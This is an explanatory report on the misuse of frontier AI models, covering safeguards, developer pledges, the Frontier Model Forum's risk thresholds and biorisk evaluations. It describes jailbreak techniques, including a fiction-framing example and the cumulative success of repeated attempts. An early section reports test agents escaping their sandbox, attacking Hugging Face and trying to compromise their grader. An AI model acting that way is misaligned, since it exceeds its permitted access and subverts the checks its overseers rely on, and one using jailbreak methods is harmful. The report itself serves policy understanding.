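# Misuse of advanced AI models as a shared concern of their developers

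## Misuse, safeguards and the bodies developers have set up

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to cause harm. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers worry most about models being used to help make biological or chemical weapons, help break into computers, and produce disinformation on a large scale. Concern centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The few companies that build them compete hard but treat misuse as a shared problem, because training one model to refuse a harmful request achieves little if a rival's model will fulfil it.

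### What counts as misuse

Intent separates misuse from accidents. If a model gets a drug dose wrong and a nurse relies on it, nobody intended the resulting harm. Intent also separates misuse from harm that an AI system does on its own initiative, as in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped the sealed-off test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

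OpenAI had asked its agents to hack inside the test, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was not misuse. It would have been misuse if a criminal had directed the same agents at the same servers. Most defences against misuse target a malicious user, and here there was no such user to refuse or ban. The remedy lay in how OpenAI contained and supervised its own systems. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which OpenAI and five other large developers belong, makes a similar distinction. It covers weapons and cyberattacks as things people could misuse AI for, and puts autonomous behaviour in a separate domain.

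Many of the abilities that make misuse possible are dual-use, meaning they serve both good and bad ends. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure of the model. Developers therefore cannot simply remove these abilities and have to train models to tell defenders from attackers, often from a few lines of text that either could have written.

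Not every answer to an alarming question does damage. What matters is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available means, such as a search engine. A baker who asks a model for a bread recipe gains almost nothing over a cookbook, but one who sends it photographs of three failed loaves and learns that the oven runs cold has gained something the cookbook could not provide. Similarly, general facts about weapons that are already in libraries matter less than sustained help with fixing repeated failures.

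### Safeguards and how they fail

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder (the Forum's word is "mitigation"). Before training a model, a developer can remove hazardous documents from the training text. It can then train the model to refuse certain requests. Once the model is in use, filters can scan inputs and outputs and block exchanges that the model itself would have allowed. The developer can also check who its customers are and restrict the most dangerous abilities to those it has vetted. It can monitor accounts over weeks, which might help it catch a person who spreads one plan over forty harmless-looking questions. Finally, it can ban the account and pass what it knows to the police or to other companies.

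Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't apply filters, vet users or ban them. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, and people with modest skill can train it to stop refusing requests.

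Oathout and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44% of them, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, sells this kind of testing. The figures measure how often models comply more than how much they help attackers, because a violating answer is not yet a working attack. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models too, so the difference between open and closed models does not neatly separate careful firms from careless ones.

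Closed models have a different weakness, the jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for picking a neighbour's lock might ask for a scene in a heist novel in which the burglar explains each step. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor bad behaviour, while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a first method for telling them apart, limited to cyber threats. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily people can deploy the technique and how easily they can discover it. The headline of *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the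 method to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors using the method reach similar ratings.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, its reports of November 2026 put that chance at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can try more than once, however. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance for one attempt. At least one of twenty attempts would then succeed about 69% of the time against the Google model and 25% of the time against OpenAI's. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to use several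 safeguards, including monitoring meant to notice twenty suspicious requests from one account.

Attackers can also switch models, a problem no developer can fix alone. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ran the same attacks against four frontier models. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest, across weapons and cyber topics, and none in the two strongest. The tests may have missed some, but that would not change the researchers' conclusion that people with bad intentions will probably try several models, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest ones within reach.

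### From a 2018 report to company pledges

Researchers were worrying about misuse well before AI models could do much harm. In February 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors from universities, civil society groups and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and they grouped the dangers into threats to digital, physical and political security. They asked AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they chose to work on, and warn those affected when they could foresee a harmful application. They also recommended adopting practices from computer security, a field with long experience in handling dangerous knowledge.

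In July 2023, seven firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for misuse before release, with help from outside experts and with biological and cyber risks among the priorities. They also promised to share information on attempts to get around safeguards, protect unreleased weights from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Four of the seven formed one within a week, according to AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum*.

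The 2023 commitments did not specify how much risk was too much. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, partly addressed this. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework containing its rules for severe risks, and to define thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how this works in practice for misuse. A developer names the main risks, sets the levels of capability that call for more scrutiny or protection, and tests whether a model has reached them. If the model has reached them and could enable serious harm without safeguards, the developer adds safeguards.

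*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. Mistral, the French developer, signed the Seoul commitments but is not on the list. The larger weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, so two firms can both keep their commitments and still give a malicious user very different amounts of help.

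On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it provides for internal controls that cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, checks by an internal team and an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, like the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

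### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities. Its member firms pay fees to fund it, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum sets out three mandates in *Our mission*: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help information move between industry, government, academia and civil society.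 Under these mandates, it has published a taxonomy of risks, and its members have signed an agreement to share information about threats.

Admission to the Frontier Model Forum depends on a company's capability and conduct. For membership, a frontier model is one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can still qualify. The Forum's *Membership* adds that an applicant must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. These rules keep out firms with no safety record, so the developers whose safeguards most worry the members are the least likely to join.

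The Forum says it does not lobby. This is its own policy, since US law allows a 501(c)(6) body to do so. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, was sceptical from the start. He told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying, and that a company speaks to policymakers on behalf of its shareholders. In the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 4 June, the Forum's director said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law. Testimony to a committee is not lobbying under US disclosure rules, and the advice may be sound, but it is still policy advice from a body funded by the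 companies concerned.

In that testimony, Meserole named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is no sign that the membership has changed since. The Forum quoted officials from every one of the six except Meta when it released its jailbreak ratings in November 2026, but that is poor evidence that Meta has left, and the Forum has not announced a departure.

Several leading developers are not members. They include Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, although both have published safety policies and signed the September accord. Mistral and Cohere are not members either, and no Chinese developer is, including DeepSeek. Some of these companies have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in, to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source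 AI alliance, saying hundreds and hundreds of companies* (2026) reports that the alliance's website lists more than 100 companies, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs the alliance. When asked whether rivals would really share what they know, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, conceded that members will always weigh whether collaboration is best for their own company.

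## How the Frontier Model Forum decides which risks belong in a safety framework

A developer's safety framework can require it to hold back a finished model or stop training the next one. Companies reserve rules this strict for a short list of risks and handle other risks under ordinary policies. In the technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes how its members draw up that list. The report surveys common practice and is not binding.

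### Four tests for severe risks

The Forum says safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks that share four features. One is heightened marginal risk, meaning that the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A model heightens marginal risk if it lets people with little skill do what only well-resourced states could do before, or if it creates an entirely new kind of risk.

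The harm must also be severe and large in scale. The Forum has in mind serious harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, but developers have not agreed on a figure. For comparison, the Forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Anthropic sets a higher threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk.

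A risk is credible if there is a believable path from the model to extreme harm. It need not be likely, and the Forum accepts that a bad enough outcome can justify listing a remote possibility. This leaves a great deal to judgement. AI developers have few records to draw on and face people who are trying to cause harm, unlike aviation engineers, who can estimate from decades of records how often a part will fail and who worry mainly about accidents. The Forum wants developers to allow for realistic advances in capability without becoming too speculative.

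The last feature is velocity and irreversibility. The harm could happen almost instantly or be impossible to undo, so a developer can't count on seeing early signs and then fixing the problem.

The Forum does not weight these four features or say outright that a risk must have all of them. OpenAI is stricter and requires a capability to meet all five of its criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Four of these correspond closely to the Forum's tests, and measurability is the addition. It is a practical requirement, because a company cannot set a threshold for an ability it cannot test. But it also means that a serious danger can stay off the list because nobody has yet built a good test for it.

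### Applying the tests to three harms

The Forum has not published verdicts on individual harms. Its criteria settle some cases fairly clearly and give poor guidance on others.

Help with a known chemical weapon is close to the Forum's own example of heightened marginal risk. It meets that test if the model can do more than repeat published facts, for instance by helping an untrained person get past repeated failures. The path to harm is credible because a private group has already carried out such an attack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Such deaths are irreversible. Severity is the least clear-cut test, since the attack killed far fewer than 1,000 people even though the cult had money and trained chemists. A developer that lists chemical weapons is judging that a model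 could help someone kill far more people.

Mass phishing sends many people fraudulent messages to trick them into giving up passwords or money. Criminals do it every day, so the path to harm is clear. A model can write a different message for each of 100,000 targets, in any language, but criminals ran phishing campaigns before they had such models. Phishing scores low on velocity and irreversibility because defenders can respond while a campaign is still running, victims can change their passwords, and banks can sometimes recover payments.

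Whether phishing counts as severe depends on whether its harms are added together. The losses across all victims over a year may be enormous, but no single campaign comes near the Forum's figure. The Forum does not say whether small harms can be combined, though its example disasters are single events, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market. A phishing email could also let an intruder into the control system of a power grid. It would then be one step in an attack that passes all four tests, so a developer has to judge the whole scenario rather than the technique.

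The election video is the hardest of the three cases. If someone releases a fake recording of a candidate confessing to a crime two days before the vote, the candidate has almost no time to refute it. Elections are rarely rerun, so the harm is fast and hard to reverse. The case is weaker on the other tests. Tools cheaper than a frontier model can already fake a video, and a stolen election has no death toll or repair bill to compare with the Forum's figure. To establish a credible path, an analyst would have to show that enough voters saw the video, believed it and changed their votes.

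One fake video hardly fits harmful manipulation, a risk that Google lists. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" when the stakes are high. That describes a model that is itself unusually persuasive, perhaps in long conversations with many voters.

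### From a vague fear to a threat model

Before developers can apply these tests, they need to narrow a worry as broad as "AI and biology" into a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Cybersecurity and national security analysts developed threat modeling. For frontier AI, developers share the work with independent researchers and specialists in each field.

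Identifying risks usually starts with preliminary research and conversations with experts. Analysts can then start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and look for points at which a model could help, or start from something a model does well and work out how people might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both, because analysts who start only from known catastrophes tend to miss new abilities, and those who look only at abilities may never establish that any of them leads to a disaster.

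Once a danger looks serious, researchers study it in more depth. They forecast when models will have the relevant abilities, survey specialists, look at the history of similar technologies, and run tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how an attack might unfold. They aim to turn a broad fear into a specific scenario, such as people of low or moderate skill making a known chemical weapon. The scenario specifies the tasks the attackers must complete, the model abilities they would exploit, and the other tools they would need. Testers can then turn the tasks into evaluations, and safeguard designers can see whether they are trying to stop a lone amateur or a professional team.

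The two thresholds for weapons in Anthropic's policy are based on threat models of this kind. The first concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The second concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that wants to develop a novel weapon. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace that specialist. The weapons Anthropic has in mind could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the threat model more closely.

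Some developers also look for dangers that are not yet on their lists, partly by studying how customers use released models. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* describes cases that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026, involving spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda, among others. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had seen, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. They are still useful for threat modelling because they record ways people have tried to misuse the models.

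### Three domains, two of them misuse

In June 2025 the Forum reported that a consensus was emerging on three domains. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Developers worry most that a model could give people with limited resources abilities that only a few well-resourced groups used to have.

The second domain is advanced cyber threats. A model might help attackers find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them, or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers typically test whether a model could enable new attacks that get past current defences, or sharply reduce the expertise that sophisticated attacks require. Because the domain is limited to advanced threats, most everyday cybercrime falls under other policies.

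The remaining domain, advanced autonomous behaviour, covers AI systems that act against human intentions, or improve themselves faster than people can respond. It is not misuse, because nobody directs these systems to do harm. The Forum wrote in 2025 that these risks had no historical precedent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which is now a precedent, though not on a catastrophic scale.

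Each member's framework covers at least two of the three domains, so a member can leave one out and still be part of the consensus. The Forum notes that governments in many countries acknowledge these risks and that international law already applies to some of them, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms from AI. This helps to explain why rival companies could agree on the list. Almost everyone opposes nerve gas, for example, but people often disagree about which claims about an election are disinformation. A list drawn up by consensus will tend to favour undisputed dangers, which are not necessarily the most serious ones.

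The Forum's later work has stayed within the same boundaries. Its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes papers on nuclear security, cyber risks, AI agents and biological tools, but none of the titles concern disinformation or child safety.

### Two thresholds in sequence

Whether a listed risk leads to restrictions on a model depends on thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum calls essential in its February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The June report divides thresholds into two types, which developers apply one after the other.

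A capability threshold is a model ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Meta gives the example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario about biological weapons. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to examine it more closely and may have to protect it better, though the model will not necessarily cause harm. The developer then applies what the Forum calls an acceptable development or deployment threshold to decide whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough to continue training or release the model. This if-then arrangement spares developers from building expensive protection years too early. It also lets them commit to a response before a nearly finished product gives them a reason to ignore the risk.

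Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how one company fills in the details. Google sets its main capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the minimum set of abilities a model would need. Because a model could cross a level between full assessments, the company also sets alert thresholds below it and runs early warning evaluations. In April 2026 it added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe. CBRN is the only misuse domain that has one so far.

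If a model reaches a capability level for misuse, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often related harms have occurred, and what comparable models on the market already allow. Google requires this assessment before releasing a model outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. That makes sense for misuse by outsiders, who have no access to an unreleased model. They could still steal the model, so Google has separate requirements for protecting the weights.

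OpenAI reached a capability threshold in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. It treated this as reason enough to act, without proof that Astra had those capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

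The case also exposed a gap that a critic had already pointed out in OpenAI's framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, explains that a High rating for biological and chemical capabilities triggers security controls and, for models released to the public, safeguards against misuse. It adds that OpenAI had not yet specified the response to a Critical rating. This leaves the company to design safeguards for that level under pressure, after the model already exists.

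Deciding whether safeguards suffice is harder than measuring capability. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Amazon wants safeguards that "appropriately mitigate" it, and Google looks for an acceptable level of risk. None of these standards is numerical. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic warns that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two developers could get the same results from the same tests on equally capable models and still disagree about whether to release them.

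### What the six members list

All six members of the Forum are among the twelve developers whose policies METR has catalogued. Anthropic and OpenAI now have two documents each. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, covers the California law and the EU's code of practice, while the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the basis of its approach.

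The table shows which kinds of misuse each document covers. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, it uses the 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since. The Meta version is the one listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

| Company and document | Version | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no |
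| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | yes | no | no | no |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | as described in July 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 1.1, July 2025 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no |
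| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | yes | no | yes | no |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Chemical and biological weapons appear in every document, but Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company does assess them under its compliance framework, and Anthropic (2026) included offensive cyber operations with biological weapons among four categories of risk when it proposed obligations for frontier developers in June. Five months later, it postponed a release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. A company may therefore delay a model over a risk for which it has set no threshold.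 Such a delay depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge, and the public cannot hold the company to it as it could to a threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI each cover more kinds of misuse in the document they write for regulators than in their voluntary one. Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in a safety framework, and these two address it mainly in their compliance documents. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, its summary did not mention manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic was including it.

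### Lists drawn up by others

The European list is the most likely reason for that addition, at least at OpenAI, which wrote its document partly for the EU. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the four risks that companies signing the code must always consider: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks through a structured process that covers a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools.

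Three of the four match the Forum's domains. Manipulation is the exception, which may be due to how Europe defines systemic risk. A template for companies by METR (2025), based on the code, defines a risk as systemic if it could cause widespread harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, or to society as a whole. An attempt to corrupt an election could qualify as harm to rights or society without an estimate of deaths or financial losses.

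A Chinese risk management framework, written by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with Concordia AI, also includes persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to 18 models across seven areas. Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation are mainly about misuse. The other four are deception by the model, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, the researchers identify who or what poses the threat, the setting in which the model operates and the ability that makes the harm possible, much as the Forum's members do in threat modelling. They also use two lines, but in a different way. A yellow line gives early warning and leads to stronger safeguards and controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a model that crosses it must not be developed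 or released further until the risk is under control.

No model crossed a red line in the tests, which ended in July 2025. None crossed the yellow line, a warning level, for cyber offence, but most crossed the one for persuasion. Among the six members' voluntary frameworks in the table, only Google's covers persuasion. However, the researchers measured shifts of opinion in dialogue, which does not show that the models could change an election result. The models are also well over a year old, so the ratings are weak evidence about current ones.

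MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, takes a much broader view. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, sorts hazards into twelve categories. One is indiscriminate weapons, and the others include violent and non-violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, defamation, invasion of privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Some of these harms don't require a malicious user. For example, a person who asks about suicide may be the one in danger. AILuminate grades a system on how often it gives unacceptable answers to test prompts. This suits harms that occur in ordinary use, but even a low rate of unacceptable answers would be inadequate if a single one helped someone release a pathogen.

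Child sexual abuse material has its own set of commitments. In April 2024 Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, and the organisation All Tech Is Human published principles for preventing the use of generative AI to produce such material. All six members of the Forum and several other developers signed up to them. Signatories commit to keeping abuse images out of training data, testing models before release for the ability to produce them, and continuing to work on prevention afterwards. These commitments don't depend on a capability threshold, because modest image models can already produce this material.

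### The harms that happen most often

Child abuse images, fraud and harassment do far more daily damage than AI-assisted nerve gas, which has caused no publicly known deaths so far. Requiring a risk to be catastrophic leaves most of these common harms out of the rules that could stop a model's release. Critics can fairly object that these priorities are backwards, because the strictest rules protect people from events that may never happen while victims of common crimes rely on weaker ones.

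The Frontier Model Forum says that a safety framework adds to ordinary risk policies, which already address a broad range of harms. Its members' documents support this. Google says that its framework complements its other responsibility and safety practices. Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out what customers may not do with its models, and the company assesses child safety and election integrity separately from its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

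There is also a good practical reason to keep the lists apart. If phishing were a capability threshold, nearly every chatbot now on sale would have crossed it. Developers would have to stop releasing models over a crime that criminals can commit without them, or treat the threshold as a formality. A habit of approving models that cross a threshold would be dangerous when the threshold concerned biological weapons.

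The reply is less convincing about how strong the ordinary policies are. A usage policy lets a company ban a fraudster, but it usually sets no limit on how much better at fraud a model may become before the company has to delay it. If a new model were twice as good as the last at defrauding pensioners, the misuse thresholds in the members' frameworks would not clearly require its developer to hold it back. The Thorn principles are evidence that rivals can make joint commitments on a frequent harm without proving that it is catastrophic. Developers could reasonably treat fraud in a similar way, with shared tests and published results instead of a threshold that halts release.

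## Biological weapons and the laboratory trial of novices

Biological attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history. The deadliest in modern American history killed five people, in 2001. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Many people therefore have relevant training, but hardly any have used it for an attack.

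Biological weapons appear in every member's framework, and Anthropic focused its weapons tests and safeguards on them first. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons. A virus, unlike most other weapons, can spread far beyond the people an attacker first targets. Biotechnology has also become cheaper and more standardised, which has removed some of the practical obstacles to misuse. A model could remove another because, unlike a website, it can help when a step goes wrong.

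Anthropic describes the danger as low in probability and high in impact. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about this risk. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI models had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. These estimates are opinions based on very little data, so the fivefold increase is more informative than either percentage.

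### Novices, scientists and states

Threat models in biology differ mainly in who the attacker is. A novice lacks both knowledge and laboratory skill, so a model would have to make up for both. A trained scientist already has the basics but might use a model to work faster or design something new. A state programme has money, buildings and teams of specialists, and might value a model that speeds up the work or makes it harder to trace.

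Developers agree most about novices. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), all six members use a version of the same "non-expert uplift" threshold, which asks whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. In May 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for helping experts develop novel threats, and Anthropic had one for moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic has since replaced its two thresholds with CB-1, for people with basic technical training, and CB-2, for a well-funded team seeking a novel weapon.

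The developers share wording but use different baselines. Amazon compared a model with the research and tools publicly available at the time, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. If the baseline moves, developers compare each new model with a world that already contains last year's models, so every model might look like a small step while the total help available keeps growing. A fixed baseline captures that growth but becomes less realistic every year. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice open and concedes that nobody has defined how much uplift counts as "significant".

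Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist with a model is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that one of them will eventually kill millions if a model makes it easy. Establishing that a model makes it easy is much harder than establishing that the model knows some biology.

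### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the skills and habits that people find hard to put into words. For example, a scientist may recognise from a slight change in appearance that a reaction is ready for the next step. If tacit knowledge is the main thing novices lack, a model could answer all their questions correctly and still not help them much.

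Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, suggested to the publication Transformer that people call some of this knowledge tacit because they cannot keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. A model can store that many facts. SecureBio designed its Virology Capabilities Test to probe hands-on knowledge, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. But the test consists of questions, so it does not measure whether a person given a good answer can carry out the laboratory work.

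Developers therefore need several kinds of test. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum sorted biology evaluations into three main methods:

- Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, which make it easy to compare models.
- In red-team exercises, specialists question a model interactively, often while playing the part of an attacker.
- Controlled studies compare people who use a model with people who use other resources, such as internet search.

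The Forum also divided the evaluations by subject: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge about making a weapon, and the ability to automate parts of that work. Benchmarks and red-team exercises test a model's abilities, but only controlled studies measure how much a person gains from using it, and many of those studies involve only written tasks.

Anthropic has run both written and laboratory studies. In its written trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than the internet-only group. This is good evidence that the model helps people plan, but the trials did not test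 whether participants could carry out their plans.

In 2024 the company also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped. Surprisingly, everyone did well, including those who had only the internet. The pilot is weak evidence about uplift because the group was so small and the tasks were fairly basic. But it gave Anthropic some reason to doubt that the need for tacit knowledge stops novices as reliably as many people assume.

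Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that publishing results could draw attention to ways of misusing models, and it recommends three tiers of disclosure. Anthropic withholds the details of its threat models for the same reason. This caution is sensible, but it means the public has to trust companies about some of the most important findings.

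### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help novices make weapons, but it could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tests for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. According to the same report, Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it depended on them.

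The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that block a narrow range of harmful help. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. Specialists had told the company that making these weapons is a long, failure-prone process and that a model would help mostly through repeated exchanges. The classifiers therefore target sustained help more than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic was especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a system's safeguards across many questions. Testers still found a few potentially effective ones, which the company says it knows how to fix.

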